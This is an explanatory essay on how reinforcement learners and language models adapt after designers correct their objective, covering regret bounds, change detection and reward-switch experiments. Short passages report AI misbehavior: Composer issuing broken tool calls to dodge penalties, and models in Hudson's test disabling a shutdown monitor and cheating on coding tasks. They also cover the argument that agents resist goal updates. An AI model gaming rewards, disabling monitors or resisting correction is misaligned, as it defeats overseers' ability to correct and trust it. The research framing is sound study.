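# Behavioral instability while a deployed learner adapts to a corrected objective

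## What a correction during deployment is, and what can go wrong before it takes hold

Composer, Cursor's coding assistant, learned to issue broken tool calls (invalid requests to read a file or run a command) on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded cases with broken calls and so never penalized them. Cursor fixed the reward, but the deployed version still issued broken calls, since a new reward doesn't change a model until the next round of training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the behavior and the fix but doesn't report how long the behavior lasted afterwards.

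Here, a *learner* is any system whose parameters or value estimates still change with new data, including a model that its makers retrain and redeploy in short cycles. Its *objective* is whatever the updates push it toward, such as a reward function, a set of preferences or a list of target answers. A *correction* is a deliberate change the designers make to that objective after the learner has trained on the old one or been deployed with it. The *transition period* runs from the correction until the learner's behavior has settled under the new objective.

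### How reward becomes behavior

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts itself so that actions with high reward become more likely. Its *policy* is the rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. Many learners also keep a *value estimate* for each action, a forecast of the reward that will follow from it. Q-learning, a standard method, revises the forecast after every step:

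new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here, s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the next situation. The discount γ makes later rewards count less than immediate ones, and the "max" term is the value of the best-rated next action. The bracket is the error in the old forecast, and the learning rate α sets how much of that error one update removes.

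This formula implies a delay after a correction. Suppose a trick has an estimated value of 10 and honest work a value of 5, each task ends after one action, and the designers cut the trick's reward to 0. With α at 0.1, each further use of the trick lowers its estimated value by a tenth, so a learner that always picks the best-rated action uses it seven more times before the estimate drops below 5. With α at 0.01, it uses the trick 69 more times. The new reward function affects the estimates only through rewards that the learner collects by acting. This is why old policies and Q-values may become suboptimal once the reward changes, as *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) remarks.

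If the correction also made another action worth 8, but the learner still estimated its value at 1, the learner would give up the trick, settle on honest work at 5 and never find the better option. To find it, the learner needs *exploration*, which means trying actions it does not currently rate best, for instance by acting at random on a small share of steps. Most of these actions turn out worse than the one it already had, and in a deployed system the users experience the worse results.

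A language model fits the same scheme. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the model's probability for each possible continuation. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. If the data are target answers, each update raises the probability of those answers. If the data are preferences, a common method first fits a reward function to the recorded choices, then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the policy to increase that reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives the usual formula for the fit, in which the probability that a person prefers one course of behavior to another is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first's total reward minus the second's.

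A neural network holds all its behavior in shared weights, so an update aimed at one kind of answer can change others too. This differs from a table of Q-values, where changing one entry leaves the others as they were.

### Corrections and changes in the world

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) gives three main reasons for designers to change a system's goal. They may have specified it wrongly, as when training for user approval made models sycophantic. The system may have learned something other than the goal they specified. Or the designers may now want something different.

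A wrongly specified reward can sometimes be fixed with a small change. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write the true reward as the designers' first attempt plus a correction term. In their driving example, a reward for average speed, meant to keep traffic flowing, could lead vehicles to block a highway on-ramp. Designers usually fix such a reward by hand, training the system, watching what it does, editing the reward and training again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead learn the correction term from human comparisons, and keep it near zero wherever the original reward already ranked the two outcomes correctly. Correcting a few transitions may be enough to recover optimal performance. The change in behavior may still be large, because lowering the reward at one step reduces the value of every plan that passes through it.

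A correction changes how the learner's behavior is scored, while the world responds to that behavior as before. When the world changes instead, as when traffic patterns shift or a joint wears out, the objective stays the same but behavior that used to earn reward stops earning it. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) gives an unusually clear example of a change in the world, in which the robot relearns how its degraded hardware moves while its learned reward predictor stays frozen.

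Much of the experimental evidence concerns changes in the world rather than corrections to the objective, and only some of it carries over. A learner updates outdated estimates from the forecast error in the same way whether a change in the world or a correction caused the error. But the two affect old data differently. Once a robot's joint has worn, old records misdescribe what an action does. After a correction, those records are still accurate except for their reward labels, which designers can replace if they can compute the new reward.

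Research on continual learning, the study of how models learn new material without losing the old, has to be applied to corrections with more care. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "virtual" drift, where new kinds of input arrive but the old answers stay right, from "real" drift, where the right answer to the same input changes. A correction is real drift, as is a worn joint if the same position now calls for a stronger push. Continual learning research rarely studies real drift, and its most popular remedy for forgetting, mixing stored old examples into the training data, can make things worse there because the old examples conflict with the new ones. Forgetting experiments are therefore better evidence about the skills a correction should preserve than about the behavior it should remove.

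### Announced or unannounced, online or in cycles

Designers know when they have made a correction, but the learning algorithm may receive no signal of it. If the correction is announced, the algorithm can respond by clearing or relabeling its stored experience, or by exploring more for a while. In an unannounced correction, only the rewards change. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey agents that adapt using the record of events in their input while their weights stay fixed. They want experimenters to report separately what changes, how the change unfolds and how visible it is, because success after an announced switch may show little more than that the system can use the announcement. The same caution applies to learners that update their weights.

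*Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) studies an intermediate case, in which the learner knows when something may change but not what changed. For each reward entry separately, the algorithm works back through older data, newest first, for as long as the observations agree within statistical error. Pooling all the data would bias the estimates for entries that changed, while starting over would discard data that is still valid for the others.

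A learner may also be unable to detect an unannounced change from its ordinary experience. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) deals with hidden changes in the environment's dynamics that leave the deployed policy's experience unchanged, so that only targeted tests reveal them. A reward correction can go undetected in the same way. If the designers raise the reward for an action the learner no longer takes, the rewards it receives stay the same. Laboratory results may overstate how well learners detect such changes, because most continual reinforcement learning methods assume tasks with clear boundaries, according to *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

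When a correction reaches users depends on how the system learns. With continuous online learning, the parameters change after every interaction or small batch, so users see the old behavior fade in many small steps. With retraining in cycles, developers collect data from a fixed version, then train and release a successor. Cursor can do this with Composer about every five hours. Users see no effect from a correction until the next release, so behavior changes in jumps. Developers can test each version before releasing it, but the first corrected version may still be trained on data from a model with the old behavior.

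Researchers disagree about whether deployed systems should keep learning. Most reinforcement learning systems stop learning at release and are retrained when their performance drops. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a system should keep learning in service wherever a trustworthy reward signal remains available and the world is too complex for the system to master. They define a problem as continual if the best agents never stop learning. A checkers program that has solved the game can stop. But when no policy within reach is optimal and the reward still shows how well the current one performs, an agent that stops learning misses improvements it could have made.

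In one experiment, a motor must swing a rod upright while friction in the joint grows over 250,000 steps. The researchers saved a copy of the learner every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without further updates. The copies' performance fell because they had never learned the larger torques that higher friction requires, while the learner that kept updating stayed near its best.

Critics can answer that developers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release, but not one that keeps changing. Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies also decay or need human intervention, and that both carry risks. They recommend monitoring during deployment and a fallback policy. Their reply shows that keeping a policy fixed is risky, but not that learning during deployment is less risky. The rusting joint example cannot settle which is riskier when an objective is corrected, because friction rises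 gradually and the reward never changes, so the learner never has to drop a behavior it was rewarded for. Behdin and colleagues do count changes in designers' goals among their reasons for continual learning, and they suggest that continual learners could adapt to new safety rules without training from scratch, but they did not test this.

### Four problems and how to measure them

*Residual behavior* is what the learner did under the old objective and still does after the correction. Its measure, tracked over time, is how often the learner repeats the old behavior, as a share of the occasions since the correction when it could have done so. The result depends on which occasions are counted. Composer made broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so a rate over all tasks could be low even if the habit had not changed.

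How long the habit lasts depends partly on how much weight the learner gives to old evidence. In an experiment in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025), a simulated walker had to match a target speed that began to drift after an initial fixed phase. The learner struggled to track the drift when it weighted all past data equally. Discounting old data helped, but too much discounting left the learner so uncertain that it could settle on poor behavior.

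That last result borders on *erratic exploration*. Once the old favorite has lost its value, the learner has to try alternatives about which it has little evidence, and its behavior may swing between them. The measure is time to recovery, which Run and Ding define as the smallest delay k after the change at which average performance over a window of w steps reaches a set fraction of what an optimal policy would earn over the same steps. This definition stops at the first good window, so it misses a later relapse. It also assumes positive scores. If the optimal policy earns −100 and the fraction is nine tenths, the learner would have to earn −90, which is impossible. Time to recovery also leaves out how much reward the learner lost on the way. Dynamic regret measures that loss by adding up the shortfall against an always-optimal policy.

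*Damage to behavior that should have stayed the same* happens because the correction changes weights that other skills also use. It is measured by the largest drop in those skills at any point. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) record the lowest accuracy each earlier task reaches at any point after the model has learned it, then average those minima.

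*Harm from relearning too fast* can result from treating the first two problems aggressively. A higher learning rate, more exploration or a shorter memory can all speed up the change, but they also make the learner act on less evidence, sometimes in ways the old policy had safely avoided. The measure is the number of safety violations between correction and recovery, where a violation means crossing a limit that the designers set independently of the reward. The rate of violations alone can mislead because it leaves out recovery time. A learner with two violations per hundred steps that recovers in 500 steps causes ten, while a learner with one per hundred that recovers in 2,000 steps causes twenty.

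A test run only after training ends examines the final version of the model, so it misses any of these problems that appeared only in earlier versions. By then the old behavior may have faded, the search is over, the damaged skill may have recovered, and the violations are in the past. The test can still catch an old habit that persists, if it includes situations that trigger the habit.

De Lange and colleagues trained an image classifier on 100 classes in 20 successive tasks, mixing in some stored examples from earlier tasks. Average accuracy at the end of training, the standard measure, was 32.9 percent. When they tested after every update, the average low point on earlier tasks was 0.5 percent. This collapse and partial recovery is called the stability gap. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) points out that researchers had paid little attention to it because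 they usually measured performance only after training on the new data had converged.

Cossu and colleagues describe a partial remedy from research on data streams, in which the model is tested on each new example before being trained on it. This gives a continuous record of performance on current material, but skills that the material leaves out need their own test sets, run just as often.

### Lag and resistance

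All four problems can arise in a learner that has no stake in its old objective and only lags behind the correction. A learner may also resist the correction because it has an incentive to prevent the update. Hudson argues that almost any goal creates this incentive, because an agent that stops pursuing a goal is less likely to achieve it. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same even if updates sent through the designated channels were guaranteed to leave the goal in place. To build such a goal, Hudson lets the agent freely accept or refuse updates, rewards each action by its expected value under the original goal as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent then gains nothing by sabotaging the update channel. Hudson tested the idea on three language models through instructions alone. The models were given coding tasks they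 could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected the cheating. With the instructions, the share of runs in which the models disabled the monitor fell from 73 percent to 1 percent, but they still cheated in 92 percent of runs, compared with 87 percent before.

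## What theory says about the cost of a changed reward

The reward a learner loses while it adapts to a correction depends heavily on whether the designers lowered the reward for something it usually does or raised the reward for something it rarely does. For example, a learner might estimate the reward for action A at 1 and for action B at 0.5. Each time it takes an action, it moves its estimate for that action a tenth of the way toward the reward it receives (α = 0.1). It takes the action with the higher estimate with probability 0.9, and otherwise picks one of the two at random (exploration rate ε = 0.1).

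Suppose the correction makes A worth 0. The learner's estimate for A falls below its estimate for B at the seventh try, as with the trick in the earlier example. The learner takes A on 95 percent of steps, so this takes seven or eight steps. Now suppose A stays at 1 and the correction raises B to 2. After n tries, the estimate for B is 2 − 1.5 × 0.9^n, which passes 1 at the fourth try. But the learner tries B only about once in 20 steps, so the switch takes about 80 steps on average, and more than 120 in about one run in seven.

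The learner encounters the removal of a reward every time it repeats the old behavior, but it has to discover an added reward. A penalty for broken tool calls, like the one Cursor introduced, lowers the reward for something the model already does, so ordinary training data contains evidence of the change.

### The price of speed

Both delays shrink if α rises to 0.5. The estimate for A then falls below B's at the second try, and B overtakes A after a single try, which takes about 20 steps. But the estimates also become noisier, and they stay that way. Each update keeps a share 1 − α of the old estimate and adds a share α of a new, noisy reward. If the reward noise has variance σ², the estimate's variance V therefore settles where V = (1 − α)²V + α²σ², which gives

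V = σ² × α/(2 − α)

This variance is 0.053σ² at α = 0.1 and 0.333σ² at α = 0.5. With σ = 1, the typical error of an estimate therefore grows from 0.23 to 0.58, which is more than the original gap between A and B. A learner with α = 0.5 would often rank the wrong action higher long after the correction was over.

More exploration can also concentrate the same harm into less time. Suppose there is a third action, C, that does harm whenever the learner tries it. At ε = 0.1, the learner now tries B once in 30 steps, so it needs 120 steps to try B four times and switch. At ε = 0.4, it needs only 30 steps. Random picks fall on C as often as on B, so the learner makes about four harmful tries before the switch in either case.

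Extra exploration also adds harm if it continues after the switch. Over the full 120 steps, a learner that keeps ε at 0.4 tries C about 16 times. One that returns to 0.1 after 30 steps tries it about seven times, still more than the four tries of a learner that never raised ε.

### Dynamic regret and its best possible rates

Theorists measure the reward lost to such delays as dynamic regret. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, write f_t(π) for the average reward of policy π in round t, where a round can be a single choice or a whole episode. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If f_t* is the average reward of the best policy for round t, and R_t is the reward the learner actually receives, then over T rounds

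dynamic regret = Σ (f_t* − R_t), summed from t = 1 to T

In the two-action example, whose rewards would have to be rescaled to fit that range, the learner loses 0.5 in reward on each of seven tries after A's reward is removed, or 3.5 in total. After B's reward is raised, it loses 1 on each of about 76 steps, or about 76 in total.

The older measure, static regret, compares the learner with the single policy that does best over the whole run. *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows that dynamic regret is never smaller than static regret, and after a correction it can be much larger. Suppose A earns 1 per step for 100 steps and then 0 for 100 steps, while B earns 0.5 per step throughout. Always taking A and always taking B both earn 100. A learner that ignores the correction and keeps taking A has a static regret of zero,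 but its dynamic regret is 50, because switching to B at the correction would have earned 150.

Wei and Luo describe how much the problem changes with two numbers. L is one plus the number of rounds at which the rewards change, so a single correction gives L = 2. Δ is the total drift, which adds up, over all rounds, the largest change in any policy's average reward from one round to the next. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem, the best achievable dynamic regret is

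min{√(LT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T}

Wei and Luo report that a learner can't improve on this even if it knows L and Δ in advance.

The square roots come from the reward a learner loses while learning in a problem that doesn't change. To detect a gap of size g between two actions despite the noise, a learner needs about 1/g² tries, each of which loses g, so it loses about 1/g in total. In n rounds it can't detect gaps much smaller than 1/√n, but it loses at most about √n in total from those. A good learner therefore loses about √n in n rounds. If T rounds are split into L stable stretches of equal length and the learner starts afresh in each, it loses about L × √(T/L) = √(LT) in total.

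The drift term covers rewards that change slightly all the time, with no stable stretches. Suppose the learner starts afresh every w rounds. It loses about √w in reward each time it relearns, or T/√w in total, and up to about wΔ in total from using data that have gone out of date since the last restart. The two losses are equal when w = (T/Δ)^(2/3), and each is then Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3). The extra √T is the loss from learning the problem once, which remains even when nothing drifts.

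For a run of a million rounds, the formulas give these values:

| What happens | L | Δ | √(LT) | Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One correction of size 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1,414 | 8,937 |
| 100 corrections of size 0.5 | 101 | 50 | 10,050 | 37,840 |
| Steady drift adding up to 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 8,937 |

The numbers are useful only for comparison, because the omitted constants can be large. The first formula gives the lower value for abrupt corrections, but under steady drift it gives a million, which provides no guarantee.

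A learner that forgets at a fixed pace doesn't reach these rates. Wei and Luo note that restarting at fixed intervals, using a fixed-length window or discounting old data by a fixed factor gives regret of L^(1/3) T^(2/3) at best, even if L is known. For one correction in a million rounds, that is about 12,600 instead of 1,414. The constant α in the worked example is a fixed discount of this kind, and the lasting variance is one of its drawbacks.

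Feng, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under General Function Approximation*, point out that if rewards keep changing drastically, there may be no algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. The average loss per round would then never shrink. Their analysis covers more general models than tables of values, but it assumes that the model can represent the optimal values exactly under every objective it will face, which nobody can check for a large neural network.

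### Noticing a change that nobody announces

To reach √(LT), a learner has to start afresh at about the right times. If the designers announce a correction, that is easy. If they don't, the learner has to notice it, and the added reward is again the hard case. Wei and Luo's algorithm, MASTER, was meant to solve this for any *base learner* that performs well in a stable problem and produces an optimistic forecast f̃_t, an upper estimate of the best reward available. They split the regret into two sums:

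Σ (f_t* − f̃_t) + Σ (f̃_t − R_t)

When a reward disappears, the learner receives less than the forecast and the second sum grows. The learner can detect this because it knows both the forecast and the reward it received. When a neglected option becomes the best one, the first sum grows, but the learner doesn't know f_t*. A base learner that has run for a long time rarely tries options it has ranked low, so it may never detect the change.

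MASTER keeps starting fresh copies of the base learner, which have no old rankings and try everything again. It works in blocks of 2^n rounds, with one copy covering the whole block. It also divides the block into pieces of every shorter length 2^m and runs a new copy on each piece with probability about √(2^m/2^n). For example, a block of 1,024 rounds contains 16 pieces of 64 rounds, and each gets a copy with probability one quarter, so about four copies of that length run. In every round, MASTER follows the shortest copy scheduled for that round and pauses the others. Short copies are meant to detect large changes quickly, and longer ones to detect changes too small to show in a few rounds.

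MASTER uses two tests to decide whether to restart. It checks for added rewards by testing whether a finished copy earned clearly more than the lowest forecast so far in the block. It checks for removed rewards by testing whether earnings since the start of the block are clearly below the forecasts. If either test is positive, MASTER discards what it has learned and starts again with a block of one round.

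Everything depends on how large a difference counts as clear. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, worked out the thresholds with their constants and logarithms included. For a copy of length 2^m, the test for added rewards requires a margin of at least

54 × (log₂T + 1) × ln(T/δ) / √(2^m)

where δ is a small allowed probability of error. In a run of a million rounds, even the longest possible copy and the most favorable δ give a margin of about 15.6. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the margin can never exceed 1. The threshold for removed rewards is a third as high, about 5.2, which is also impossible. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that a run needs at least 1.24 billion rounds before both thresholds come within reach. With the settings Wei and Luo propose for the simplest problem, a choice between two options,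 it needs 143 billion. The guarantee itself is no better than the trivial statement that regret can't exceed T until the run reaches about 4 × 10^14 rounds.

Simulations agreed with the calculation. Gerogiannis and colleagues ran MASTER 4,000 times in each of several settings with five options and 100,000 steps, and it never declared a change. It did about as well as an algorithm that restarted at random on one step in twenty. An algorithm with a standard statistical change detector did much better, though not in every setting. In runs with ten changes, it declared an average of 8.3 when the rewards of a random set of options shifted by 0.1 to 0.4, but only 1.2 when the worst option became the best by at most 0.05, which is the hardest case of an added reward.

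MASTER's problems go beyond constants, because *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) reports an error in its proof. The proof conditions on an event that changes the probabilities of the random draws that schedule the copies, but it keeps using the original probabilities. Gerogiannis and colleagues know of no repair, and without that step the regret bound doesn't follow. The best rates still hold as limits on what is possible, and Wei and Luo credit earlier, more specialized algorithms with reaching √(LT) without knowing L in *bandit* problems, where one choice doesn't affect the next situation. But the claim that one general method reaches the rates across reinforcement learning, without being told anything about the changes, no longer has a proof.

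DARLING, the replacement, tests directly for changes in rewards or transitions. At regular intervals it sets the learner aside for one episode, acts completely at random, and uses the results only for this test. The detector tries every split of a record of rewards into an earlier and a later part, and reports a change if separate averages for the two parts fit the record much better than a single average. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee less regret than about √(states × actions × steps³ × changes × episodes), where steps is the length of an episode. They also prove that DARLING matches this bound, up to logarithms, in problems small enough to write out as a table.

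Their proof requires that the changes be far enough apart for the detector to collect data on both sides, and that random actions reach every state often enough. The second condition is doubtful for a coding assistant, since random edits would almost never produce a working program. DARLING still earned more reward than MASTER and the other algorithms tested, even though almost all of the group's experiments broke the conditions. But random probing has the same drawback as a higher ε, because some probes will land on actions like C.

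### What an announcement is worth

An announcement makes the probes unnecessary, but it is less clear how much else it helps. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a learner that isn't told when the reward changes with one that restarts at exactly the right moments. The uninformed learner uses a method called DAL, which, much like DARLING, combines a base learner with a detector and forced exploration. If the changes are detectable and far enough apart, and probing adds no more regret than learning does, DAL's regret grows at the same rate as the perfectly timed learner's.

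By this standard, announcing a change doesn't improve the rate, but it removes the detection delay and the need for probing, and it makes the conditions on the changes unnecessary. This helps most with small corrections, because the number of observations needed to detect a shift grows with the noise variance divided by the square of the shift. Halving the size of a correction roughly quadruples that number.

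However, even a perfectly timed restart is wasteful, because a correction usually changes only a few rewards and a restart also discards everything the learner knew about the rest. Run and Ding separate the choice of what to compare a learner with, which dynamic regret specifies, from the choice of which past data should still count. They say there is much less theory about the second choice for agents that adapt from their context.

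Maity and colleagues study a learner that keeps a table of estimates and chooses a separate cutoff for each entry's old data. The learner is given an upper limit φ on the fraction of entries that can change with each deployment. If each deployment supplies n observations and φ times the number of states is at most 2, the learner's long-run average shortfall from the best policy is at most about √(φ/n). It needs to keep summaries of only about 1/φ past deployments.

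By the same analysis, restarting at every boundary would give a loss of about 1/√n. Knowing that at most one entry in 200 changes would reduce that loss by a factor of about 14. Maity and colleagues tested the method on simulated problems with 50 states and 4 actions, where one reward entry and one row of transition probabilities changed each time. Over the last 40 deployments, its loss was 65 percent lower than that of a learner that used one common cutoff for all its data. The reduction was 28 percent when four reward entries and four rows changed each time. A learner that pooled all past data got worse as deployments accumulated.

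The advantage over restarting is likely to be smaller for a real correction. The bound contains a factor, left out above, for how heavily a policy can concentrate on a few state-action pairs. This factor is 1 if visits are spread evenly, but in the worst case it equals the number of pairs, which is 200 here. Multiplying 200 by φ = 0.005 gives 1, and the bound then shows no advantage over restarting. Designers tend to correct things a learner does often, and such corrections are closer to the worst case than to an even spread.

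The analysis also assumes that every pair keeps appearing in the data, whatever the current policy prefers. In the two-action example, this means the learner would keep observing B regularly. The result therefore shows how much an announcement helps a learner decide which old data to keep, but it provides little information about the 80 steps spent finding out that B has improved.

Designers could remove that delay by telling the learner the new rewards outright. Fei and colleagues study such a learner, which sees the whole reward function after each episode, including the rewards for actions it didn't take. The effects of its actions stay the same, but it has to learn them. This is close to a deliberate correction, and one of their examples is a person who teaches a robot by changing its rewards.

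Their regret bound has two parts. One comes from exploration, because the learner must still find out where its actions lead. The other comes from the changing rewards, and it remains even though the learner sees every reward, because each update changes the policy by a limited amount. An update multiplies the odds between two actions by e^(α × d), where d is the difference in their estimated values and α is now the step size of the policy. If a policy chooses the old action 999 times in 1,000 and the correction makes the other action better by 1, then with α = 0.1 the learner needs about 70 updates before the two are equally likely.

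This behavior remains even when the learner has nothing left to learn about the reward. Fei and colleagues limit it by resetting the policy at regular intervals, which discards the accumulated odds. A second version of their algorithm also tries to predict the next change, which reduces only the regret from changing rewards. Both guarantees assume that the learner knows roughly how far the best policy will move in total. That distance can be large even when the reward changes only slightly.

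### The computation after a one-entry change

A learner that knew the new reward and the effects of every action would still have to work out what to do. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) ask how long this takes when a problem that has already been solved changes at a single state-action pair. In the worst case, the whole policy cannot be updated quickly, because one change can raise the value of a state and so change the best action in almost every other state. They therefore require only an approximate value for the starting state, kept up to date through a long series of changes.

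Papadimitriou and Peng prove that, in the worst case, handling each change takes time almost proportional to states × actions × steps, averaged over the series of changes. For a million states, ten actions and 100 steps, that is about a billion operations for every one-entry change, close to the size of the entire problem. No faster method could even reliably determine whether the best policy earns at least a quarter of the maximum reward or at most a hundredth of it. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that a standard logic problem has no algorithm much faster than trying every possibility. The changes in the proof alter where an action leads, but Papadimitriou and Peng state the result for changed rewards too.

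Adding a new action takes much less time. The time per addition depends on the number of steps and the accuracy required, but not on the number of states. A new action can only raise a state's value, so estimates move in one direction and the algorithm can ignore increases too small to matter. When an existing entry changes, values can rise and then fall again, and the algorithm loses this speed advantage. This reverses the order in the two-action example, where the improved action took longest to adopt, but the delay there came from finding the improvement, whereas Papadimitriou and Peng's learner is told about each change.

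This is a worst-case result, so typical corrections may take less computation. Papadimitriou and Peng leave open what happens when a neural network or other model approximates the values, though they expect a similar result. They take the result as a reason to consider restarting instead of updating, and suggest exploring more after each change and starting from scratch once that stops helping. For a large deployed model, starting from scratch would mean repeating expensive training, so it may be impractical even when it takes less computation in theory.

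### What a bound on total loss allows

All the regret bounds above limit total regret over the whole run. For one correction in a million rounds, √(LT) is about 1,414. A learner stays within that total if it loses 0.0014 in every round, which users would hardly notice. It also stays within the total if it behaves perfectly except right after the correction, when it loses the maximum possible reward 1,414 times in a row and so fails completely during those rounds. A bound that holds only for expected regret also averages over runs, so it can hold even if a few runs are very bad, as long as many others are good.

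A learner that does its harm faster can even have lower regret. In the example with three actions, suppose C gives a reward of 0. Until the switch to B, the learner with ε = 0.1 accumulates a dynamic regret of about 120, and the one with ε = 0.4 accumulates about 30. Both try C about four times, but the second does so within 30 steps.

If C does much more harm than its reward of 0 reflects, dynamic regret doesn't measure the extra harm. Designers could give C a large negative reward, but the learner in the example would keep trying it, because its random picks don't depend on its estimates. To prevent that, designers need a separate constraint on which actions the learner may try, such as a shield.

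## Experiments with reward switches: outdated values, memories and models

One changed reward can alter the best action in almost every situation, as in Papadimitriou and Peng's worst case. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test to see how learners cope with this. A learner observes a new reward in one small area, and the experimenters check whether its behavior changes everywhere else.

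The learner moves through a space with two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Reaching T1 earns a reward of 4, reaching T2 earns 2, and there are no other rewards. The learner can enter a small zone around T1 but cannot leave it. In phase 1, the learner trains from starting positions all over the space until its behavior settles. In phase 2, the experimenters cut the reward at T1 to 1 without any signal to the learner. They also start every training episode inside the zone, so the learner encounters the new reward but not the rest of the space. In phase 3, the learner again trains from starting positions all over the space, with the reward at T1 still 1.

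The cut reverses the best direction almost everywhere because of discounting. If T1 is d₁ steps away and T2 is d₂ steps away, the learner should head for T1 before the cut whenever 4γ^d₁ is larger than 2γ^d₂. Van Seijen and colleagues used γ = 0.97 on a grid of 25 by 4 squares. With that discount, the target with the larger reward, which is T1 before the cut and T2 after it, is the better choice unless it is at least 23 steps farther away than the other. On a grid 25 squares long, the difference in distance is smaller than that from nearly every square, so the learner should turn around after the cut. T1 remains the best choice only inside the zone, because the learner can't get out.

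To pass, a learner must have a *model* (an estimate of where each action leads and what reward it earns) and *plan* (compute values from that model). In phase 2, a model-free learner, like the Q-learner in the earlier examples, learns only about the zone.

Van Seijen and colleagues paused training at intervals during phase 3, started the learner between the two end points and counted how often it failed to reach T2. They calculated the LoCA regret by multiplying each failure rate by the number of training steps between tests and adding the results. A planner that recomputed all its values from its model had a regret of zero on the grid, even when it learned the model at a tenth of the normal speed. Sarsa(λ), a standard model-free method, had a regret of about 14,900, equivalent to failing every attempt for that many training steps, and about 134,800 when it learned at a tenth of the normal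 speed.

### Plans that are only half updated

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). In every phase, they measured average reward from starting positions across the whole space, switching learning off during each measurement. A learner counts as adaptive if it comes close to the best possible reward in both phase 1 and phase 2.

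One experiment compared three planners on a grid where a quarter of all moves went in a random direction. All three stored their values in a table and updated one value per step. The first used a model that predicted the next square and updated the value of a square picked at random. The second used the same kind of model but updated only the value of its current square. The third also updated squares picked at random, but its model predicted the position two steps ahead.

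The three planners did about equally well in phase 1. In phase 2, the first planner learned to go to T2, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and usually earned nothing. Sarsa(λ) did better than those two because it kept going to T1, where it still collected the reward of 1. All four learned the right behavior in phase 3, once they could train across the whole grid.

A small example shows how the second planner can get stuck. Suppose the zone is the last two squares of a corridor before T1, and moves always go in the chosen direction. After phase 1, the zone squares have values of 4 and 3.88, and the next three squares outward have values of 3.76, 3.65 and 3.54. In phase 2, the planner stands only on the zone squares, so their values fall to 1 and 0.97 while the others stay the same. On the first square outside the zone, a step inward now looks worth 0.94 and a step outward 3.54,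 so the planner steps outward. On the next square, the inward neighbor still has its old value of 3.76, so the planner steps back. It repeats these two moves until the episode ends.

Sarsa(λ) avoids this loop because it stores a value for each action on each square, and phase 2 doesn't change those values outside the zone. The agent's behavior there is outdated but consistent.

The third planner fails because its model depends on its old policy. The model takes only the first of the two actions as input and assumes the second is whatever the planner usually did in phase 1. Outside the zone, that was a step toward T1. The model therefore predicts that a step toward T2 will leave the planner where it started, and it can't represent a walk to T2.

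A measure of residual behavior would not detect the back-and-forth movement. By that measure the correction worked, because neither planner heads straight for T1 any more, but both earn less than a learner that ignored the correction. The test makes the loop look more permanent than it would be in a system that keeps learning. In the corridor example, further updates would reduce the old values, but only by a few percent per visit, because each square's value is computed from neighbors whose values are also out of date.

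### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

Van Seijen and colleagues had already found that models tied to the old policy adapt badly, and that the problem does not show up in ordinary training. They compared models that predicted one, two and five steps ahead. When the learners started from scratch on the changed task, the five-step model had the lowest regret, about 34,500, compared with 43,000 for the one-step model. After training on the old reward, the one-step model's regret fell to about 1,700, but the five-step model's was about 34,800, so the earlier training had not helped it.

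Wan and colleagues also tested MuZero, a neural-network planning system that had achieved the best results of its time on Atari video games. The task was Mountain Car, in which a weak cart must rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was standing nearly still at the bottom. With its best settings, MuZero adapted faster than Sarsa(λ), which has no model. Its regret was about 2,200, against 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), but that is still well above zero for a very simple task. They think part of the reason is that MuZero computes new values only for the situations it visits, much like the second planner on the grid. PlaNet, another system that plans with a learned model, couldn't solve this version of Mountain Car in the first place, so it got no score.

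Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and its relative DreamerV2 on a task that suited them better. A simulated arm with two joints had to hold its tip on one of two targets in opposite corners, and the learner saw only small camera images. Both systems did well before the change, but neither adapted in phase 2.

These findings from 2020 to 2022 cover systems of that time, tested in small simulations with a single reward to unlearn. The October survey *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) still takes them as evidence that learning a model and planning with it are not enough for a learner to revise what changed and keep what still holds. The survey also calls the test narrow, because the test covers only one local change of reward in a task that keeps restarting.

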